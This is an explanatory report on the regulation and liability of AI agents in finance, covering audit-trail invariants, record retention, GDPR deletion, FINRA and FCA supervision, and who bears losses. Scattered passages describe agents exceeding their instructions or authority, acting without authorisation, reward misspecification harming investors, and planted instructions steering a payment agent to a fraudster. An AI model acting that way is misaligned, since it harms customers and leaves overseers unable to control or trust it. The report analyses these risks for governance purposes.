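*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. The older process handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers.

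US law requires a lender that rejects an applicant to state the factors it actually considered. The lender therefore needs to reconstruct each decision, and Guda and colleagues reduce this to five conditions, which they call control invariants:

1. **Case-bound continuity.** Every tool call, policy lookup, model request and decision carries the same case number, with no gaps in the sequence.
2. **Least-privilege tool access.** The agent uses only the tools that its role and task allow.
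3. **Current-policy grounding.** Every decision that depends on a policy uses the approved version in force at that moment.
4. **Inference-boundary redaction.** The model receives only selected fields, after software has removed personal details.
5. **Decision-evidence reconstruction.** The case number alone is enough to recover the tools, policy, redactions and factors behind the decision.

Software tests these conditions before the system saves a decision. Guda and colleagues prove that the test returns "complete" if and only if all five conditions hold, so an auditor can decide whether a case complied from its case number alone. If the test returns anything else, the case goes to a person. The computation needed for the test depends on the number of events in the case, not the size of the whole log, which matters once the log has grown for several years.

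The proof follows almost directly from the way the test works, since it checks each condition in turn. Its value to a company depends on the assumptions:

- Every tool call and model request goes through the controls.
- The log contains every field that the test examines.
- The systems that supply the answers, such as the list of approved policies, are correct.
- The redaction software runs in a location where the law allows the data to be.
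- Nobody can change or delete log entries unnoticed.

Guda and colleagues consider the first assumption the most likely to fail in practice. A script that bypasses the controls doesn't record an event, so the test can return "complete" for a case that broke the rules. A complete record can also document a wrong decision.

### What went wrong in practice

The system's logs of tool calls initially didn't include the case number, so an auditor who started from a rejected applicant couldn't reliably find the documents and checks behind the rejection. The developers fixed this by requiring a case number on every call, but they had to change and retest every tool. A company that is still building its tools can avoid this rework by including the number from the start.

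The agents also applied an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the new document was still waiting for a reviewer to approve it for the agents' use. In the meantime, the agents kept imposing the check on people who no longer needed it. The internal audit team found the problem, which the monitoring had missed. (The paper describes the reviewer's sign-off both as the cause of the delay and as part of the remedy, so the order of events is unclear.)

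A full record wouldn't have prevented this, because the old version was still the latest approved one. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to a person whenever a newer version is waiting for approval.

An access review found a third problem: service accounts had far more permissions than any one task required. The company's identity system assigned permissions by job role and had no role for an agent with a narrow task. Nobody had misused the accounts, but the company couldn't show an auditor that the agents had been unable to exceed their instructions.

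The people who reported these findings worked on the system, and its audit records are confidential. They published a reference version of the software with invented data, so others can test the method but can't verify the reported results.

### How long to keep the records

Retention duties depend on the type of record and the company's business, and most of them don't mention agents:

| Records | Who must keep them | Usual period |
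|---|---|---|
| Customer orders in the US | Brokers, under SEC Rule 17a-4 | Three years; six for ledgers of trades and accounts |
| Orders and trades in the EU | Investment firms | Five years |
| Invoices and ledgers in Germany | Most businesses | Eight years for invoices, ten for ledgers |
| Tax records in the US | Taxpayers | At least three years in most cases |
| Cloud activity logs | No general rule | Set by contract, audit or sector rules |

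Rule 17a-4 also controls how brokers store electronic records. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that brokers once had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023 they have been able to choose an audit-trail alternative, which allows changes if the system can recreate the original. The trail must include:

- every change to the record and every deletion
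- the date and time of each action that creates, changes or deletes it
- the identity of the individual responsible, if applicable
- any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original.

If someone changes a trading agent's order from 500 shares to 12 in the broker's records, the system must still be able to produce the entry for 500. The rule calls for an individual's identity, so a broker whose agent creates records should log the agent's identity as well. According to FINRA (2022), the system must also be able to export a record with its audit trail.

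It is less clear whether the rule covers everything an agent does before placing an order. In *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), the law firm Snell & Wilmer advises brokers to treat logs of intermediate tool calls and data requests as records under Rule 17a-4, though this is the firm's advice and not the rule's wording.

Brokers should also check where an agent's supplier keeps the logs. The SEC lets a cloud provider sign a lighter undertaking only if the broker can get to its own records without the provider's help, which rules out a broker that has to ask the supplier to copy or decrypt them.

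A cloud provider's default settings may not keep enough records. Amazon's event history covers only the last 90 days, less than the period a SOC 2 audit often examines. A company that never set up longer storage would have lost most of the evidence by the time the auditor asked for it. The default history also leaves out many actions on data, such as reading a stored file, so the company may have to turn on that logging separately.

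### Keeping evidence while deleting personal data

A record detailed enough to reconstruct a decision can contain a lot of personal data. The platform agent may read a support ticket that mentions a customer's illness, and a full log would keep that detail. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can also ask companies to delete their data.

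The GDPR lets a company refuse to delete personal data that EU or national law requires it to keep, so a supplier can't make it delete an invoice that German tax law still covers. The exception doesn't justify keeping the agent's entire conversation for eight years. It also doesn't cover duties under US law, so a broker subject to both the GDPR and Rule 17a-4 would need another ground for refusing, such as needing the data for a legal claim.

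Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the log has to store content separately from the evidence. In *aiAuthZ*, each entry's hash covers the decision and a hash of the content, and the content is stored in an encrypted field. When the retention period ends, software clears that field and logs the deletion. The chain can still be verified, and the decision remains on record. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly propose registering only a hash of a conversation and keeping the text elsewhere.

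A hash can still reveal short or predictable content. Someone who suspects that a deleted field contained a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing prevents this, if the company deletes that value along with the content. Trace numbers also need protection, because they can link a person's activity across services.

Separate storage lets a company keep each part for a different period. It might keep the parameters, policy decision and approval as long as the invoice, and delete emails and tickets after six months unless someone has opened an investigation. If a supplier disputes a payment after nine months, a plain hash of a deleted email can still confirm that the supplier's copy matches the email the agent read. If the supplier has no copy either, the company can show that the agent read an email but not what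 it said.

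## Who is responsible for what the agent did

A complete audit record can show that a billing agent paid the wrong account and that the treasurer approved the payment. It doesn't determine who must answer to a regulator for the mistake or who bears the loss. Those are separate questions, because a regulator can fine a broker for weak controls even if no customer lost money, and a customer can lose money even if every firm involved followed the rules.

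Responsibility for an agent's actions always falls on a person or a company, because software can't pay a fine or compensate anyone. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### FINRA and the duty to supervise

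Financial regulators broadly agree that a firm's existing duties apply whatever technology it uses, and that the firm can't pass those duties to the software or its supplier. Ruppert, who runs FINRA's regulatory operations, wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (27 January 2026) that FINRA intends its rules for US brokerage firms to be technology neutral and that they still apply when a firm uses generative AI. These observations added no new requirements.

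The 2026 edition of FINRA's annual oversight report, published in December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). An agent may act without human approval, exceed the authority its user meant to give, or mishandle sensitive data. Its reasoning may have too many steps for anyone to trace. Ruppert also notes that a general-purpose agent may not know enough about the securities business, and that a badly designed reward may train it to pursue something that harms investors.

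FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, gives firms more specific advice. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), it suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes. Taken literally, the last suggestion rules out any agent that trades or pays. The suggestion isn't a rule, so a broker can still deploy such an agent, but should expect to explain which other controls make it safe.

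FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, with written procedures and named supervisors. The rule was designed around employees, so it has the firm supervise its "associated persons" and a qualified principal review its securities transactions. A program isn't an associated person, so the firm has to make one of its associated persons responsible for the agent.

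FINRA expects firms to tailor their written procedures to the technology they use, according to DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025). For a broker's own trading agent, the procedures could name the responsible principal, list the permitted shares and order sizes, and state which alerts reach the principal and how quickly. Rule 3110 allows reviews based on risk, so the principal doesn't have to read every order, but a firm that reads only a sample must be able to show why the sample would reveal a serious error. One bad trade or a year without losses isn't enough to show whether the supervision was reasonable.

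### What the FCA expects in Britain

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) covers regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the agent or bought it. They have to show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and which controls would work under stress. Under the UK's senior managers regime, the FCA can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. So neither a bank that buys a faulty payment agent nor its executive in charge of payments can answer the FCA by blaming the supplier.

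Firms also need to prepare for customers who send their own agents. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities that would create.

Refusing autonomous payments may also carry a risk for firms. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the law firm Freshfields (2026) asks whether this effectively obliges them to accommodate such payments if customers want to make them.

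A developer may need a licence even if it never holds a customer's money. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, puts the boundary where an agent stops giving information and starts moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions. Calling the business a technology provider makes no difference. A company that sells trading agents to British consumers could therefore need authorisation. A company that uses a billing agent to pay its own suppliers shouldn't need it, because it provides no payment service to anyone else.

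The FCA has become more open to changing its rules. In December 2025, its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said it would hold bosses responsible under the existing regimes, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). By March, the FCA was considering whether agent payments needed new regulation, and Payment Expert (2026) described consent and liability as unresolved across the industry. After Rusu gave a speech in October, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA planned a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA hasn't yet set a date for the policy workshop it promised in November.

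The Mills Review, which Sheldon Mills led for the FCA, asked how agents would affect retail finance over the coming decade and whether big technology companies would take over banks' relationships with customers, according to the law firm Linklaters. Accounts of Mills's position differ. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* says he called for tougher rules. GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* says he did not call for a new regime and preferred agent standards within Open Finance, Britain's framework for sharing financial data. GoCardless, a payment company, also favours that approach. Both accounts could be right, since new standards within an existing framework still add obligations.

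In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator proposed guidelines on AI risk that covered agents and set expectations for boards and senior managers. A voluntary government framework for agents followed in January 2026, and it also keeps people accountable for what agents do.

### What SR 26-2 and the EU AI Act leave out

In April 2026, the US banking agencies issued SR 26-2, new guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a statistical model that predicts loan defaults but not an agent that can move money. Banks must still operate safely and obey consumer law when they use agents, but they lack an agreed description of adequate testing. A bank and its examiner may therefore disagree about whether an agent was ready for use. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), state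 attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would suit agents, but they usually don't apply to agents that trade shares, pay suppliers or resize databases. The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose, and those purposes aren't on the list. A high-risk system must log events automatically and allow human oversight. The company using it must assign competent people to that oversight and generally keep the logs for at least six months.

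Two of the three agents could still become high-risk if their work changed. The billing agent probably would if it assessed private customers' creditworthiness before letting them pay in instalments. The platform agent could if it served as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, though managing a shop's database is far from enough to qualify.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For a European bank or investment firm, the algorithmic-trading rules and DORA currently require more of these agents than the AI Act does.

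### Robinhood's disclaimer and the 13 questions

When a customer connects her own agent to a regulated broker, the broker hasn't chosen the agent and may know little about it. Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that Robinhood classes connected agents as third-party tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit. Robinhood's disclosures place the entire risk of the agent's trades on the customer, along with the risk of what happens to her data once the AI provider has it.

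A disclaimer can't cancel a broker's duties under US securities law, which voids any contract term that waives compliance with it. The controls that the Market Access Rule requires must therefore work no matter who sent the order. The disclaimer has more effect on whether Robinhood is responsible for a trade that didn't suit the customer. A broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade, and Robinhood can argue that it recommended nothing, though that argument is weaker for the agents built into its own app.

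Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026) names the eight House Democrats who wrote to the SEC about this in June. Their letter, on the website of the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), contains 13 questions, with a deadline of 31 July. The most important for liability are these:

- Does a customer's use of an outside agent limit any of the broker's duties?
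- When must an agent's developer register as a broker or investment adviser?
- What liability do developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors?
- Must an agent, or whoever controls it, act in the user's best interest?
- Does the SEC have enough authority, or does Congress need to act?

In the letter, Foster and colleagues also ask whether the SEC has required limits on funding and order size, approval procedures or transaction logs. They complain that AI companies have operated largely outside securities regulation, although their systems make or enable investment decisions. They urge the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in predictive software.

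*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports that the SEC had not publicly replied to the letter by 13 August, and no public reply appears to have followed since. The SEC may have answered privately. Brokers and customers are in the same position as before the letter was sent.

### Whether the agent's deal binds its user

If the billing agent orders 400 boxes of paper instead of 40, the company that uses it will usually owe for all 400. US law generally treats the program as the company's tool, not its legal agent, because a legal agent is normally a person with authority to act for someone else. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

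A company may be able to contest an order its agent placed. Federal law recognises contracts made by programs only if the program's action is legally attributable to the company, so the company could argue that it isn't bound when the agent ignored its instructions. That argument is weak if the company connected the agent to the supplier's ordering system, because the supplier had good reason to rely on the order. A better defence is that the supplier knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake. This would be easier to prove if, for example, a ten-person office had ordered 40,000 boxes.

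It is less clear whose knowledge counts when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a program that had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. The exchange had reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with the seller. To decide whether the seller had known about the buyers' mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew and intended, which made sense because the program followed fixed rules. That test is harder to apply to a language model, because its developer can't foresee particular trades and the customer may have written only "buy promising shares".

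### When a payment exceeds the customer's instructions

Suppose a customer tells her agent to send 200 dollars to a contractor. It sends 2,000, and the contractor disappears. Whether she gets the 1,800 dollars back depends largely on whether the law regards the payment as unauthorised:

| Account | A thief uses a credential stolen from the agent | The agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
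| US consumer's bank account | She bears up to $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and more if she waits | She probably bears the loss |
| US consumer's credit card | She bears at most $50 | Depends on whether the agent appeared to have authority |
| EU consumer's bank account | The bank refunds her, less up to 50 euros, unless she was grossly negligent | Unsettled |
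| US company's bank account | The company usually bears it if the bank followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure | The company bears it |

The entry for US bank accounts comes from Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The rule doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave her card or password to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, if a relative or colleague exceeds the authority she gave them, she is fully liable for their transfers until she tells the bank that they may no longer make any. The rule wasn't written with software in mind, and a court could decide that an agent isn't a "person" under it, but if the court applies the same logic, the customer bears the 1,800 dollar loss.

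Credit card holders can also dispute a charge for goods that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. This helps if the merchant sent the wrong item, but not if it sent exactly what the agent ordered.

If a customer didn't consent to a payment, European law requires her bank to refund it by the end of the next business day. The bank has to prove that she authorised the payment, and a log showing that the right password was used isn't necessarily enough. The bank could argue that giving the password to an agent was gross negligence. Another rule covers payments through a merchant, such as most card purchases, when the customer didn't approve an exact amount. She can claim a refund within eight weeks if the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. This rule could protect users of open mandates better than the rules on unauthorised payments do.

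The law firm Pinsent Masons suggests that UK regulators might test authorisation in two stages. They would first establish what the user allowed, such as a budget of £100, and then check whether each payment stayed within that limit. The company that deployed the agent might bear some responsibility for keeping payments within the limit. A signed mandate would be good evidence at both stages.

All these rules work poorly when an outsider plants an instruction that makes the agent pay a fraudster. The customer authorised the agent, the agent made the transfer, and the fraudster never had her password. The payment therefore looks like her own in the bank's records, even though she seems to be a victim of theft.

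### Banks' new terms

Several large US banks have tried to settle responsibility by contract. According to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, Wells Fargo's terms have made customers responsible since 24 November 2026 for what outside agents do in their accounts, including mistakes. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reported in October that banks were rewriting their terms to ban personal agents, some of which had already acted without authorisation.

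These terms can't take away a consumer's rights under Regulation E, because the statute behind it voids such waivers. They may change little when an agent merely exceeds its instructions, since the regulation probably already leaves that loss with the customer. They matter more in disputed cases, where a customer who reads that she is responsible for everything might not file a claim she could win.

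California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### Customer, bank or developer

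The customer chooses the agent, writes its instructions and keeps any profit. If her broker had to repay every loss, she could tell the agent to put 10,000 dollars into one volatile share, keep the gain if it rose and claim the loss back if it fell. Bearing the losses also gives her a reason to set limits and leave approvals on. But she can't inspect the model or test it against planted instructions, and a mistake that a bank would hardly notice could cost her a month's rent.

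A bank or broker can often prevent the loss at the lowest cost. A single hard limit, or a short delay on payments to new payees, protects every customer, and the firm can spread the remaining losses across all of them. The main difficulty is that the firm may not see what the customer authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that this problem came up at a November conference. A bank that had to cover every such loss would also have a strong reason to block agents.

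At the same conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Only the provider can correct a fault in a model that thousands of people use, and liability would give it a reason to do so before release. The argument is weaker if the user gave vague instructions or a broker failed to apply a limit, because the provider controls neither.

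At present, developers rarely pay for losses their agents cause. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, if a billing agent that costs 6,000 euros a year sends 40,000 euros to the wrong account, the company would recover at most about 6,000 euros. New EU product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, make software producers liable for defects, but only for harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property and lost private data. The rules do not cover a bad trade, a misdirected payment or a company's deleted database.

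European payment law already has an arrangement that lawmakers could extend to agents. Licensed companies called payment initiation services send payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first, and the service must then compensate the bank if the service was at fault. The service must carry insurance or a comparable guarantee for such claims.

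A similar rule for agents would spare the customer having to prove whether the model, the bank or a planted instruction caused her loss. It would have to treat a payment beyond her instructions as unauthorised, which current law doesn't clearly do. It would also need a licensed company behind every agent, because the bank has nobody to claim from if she runs a freely downloadable model on her own computer.
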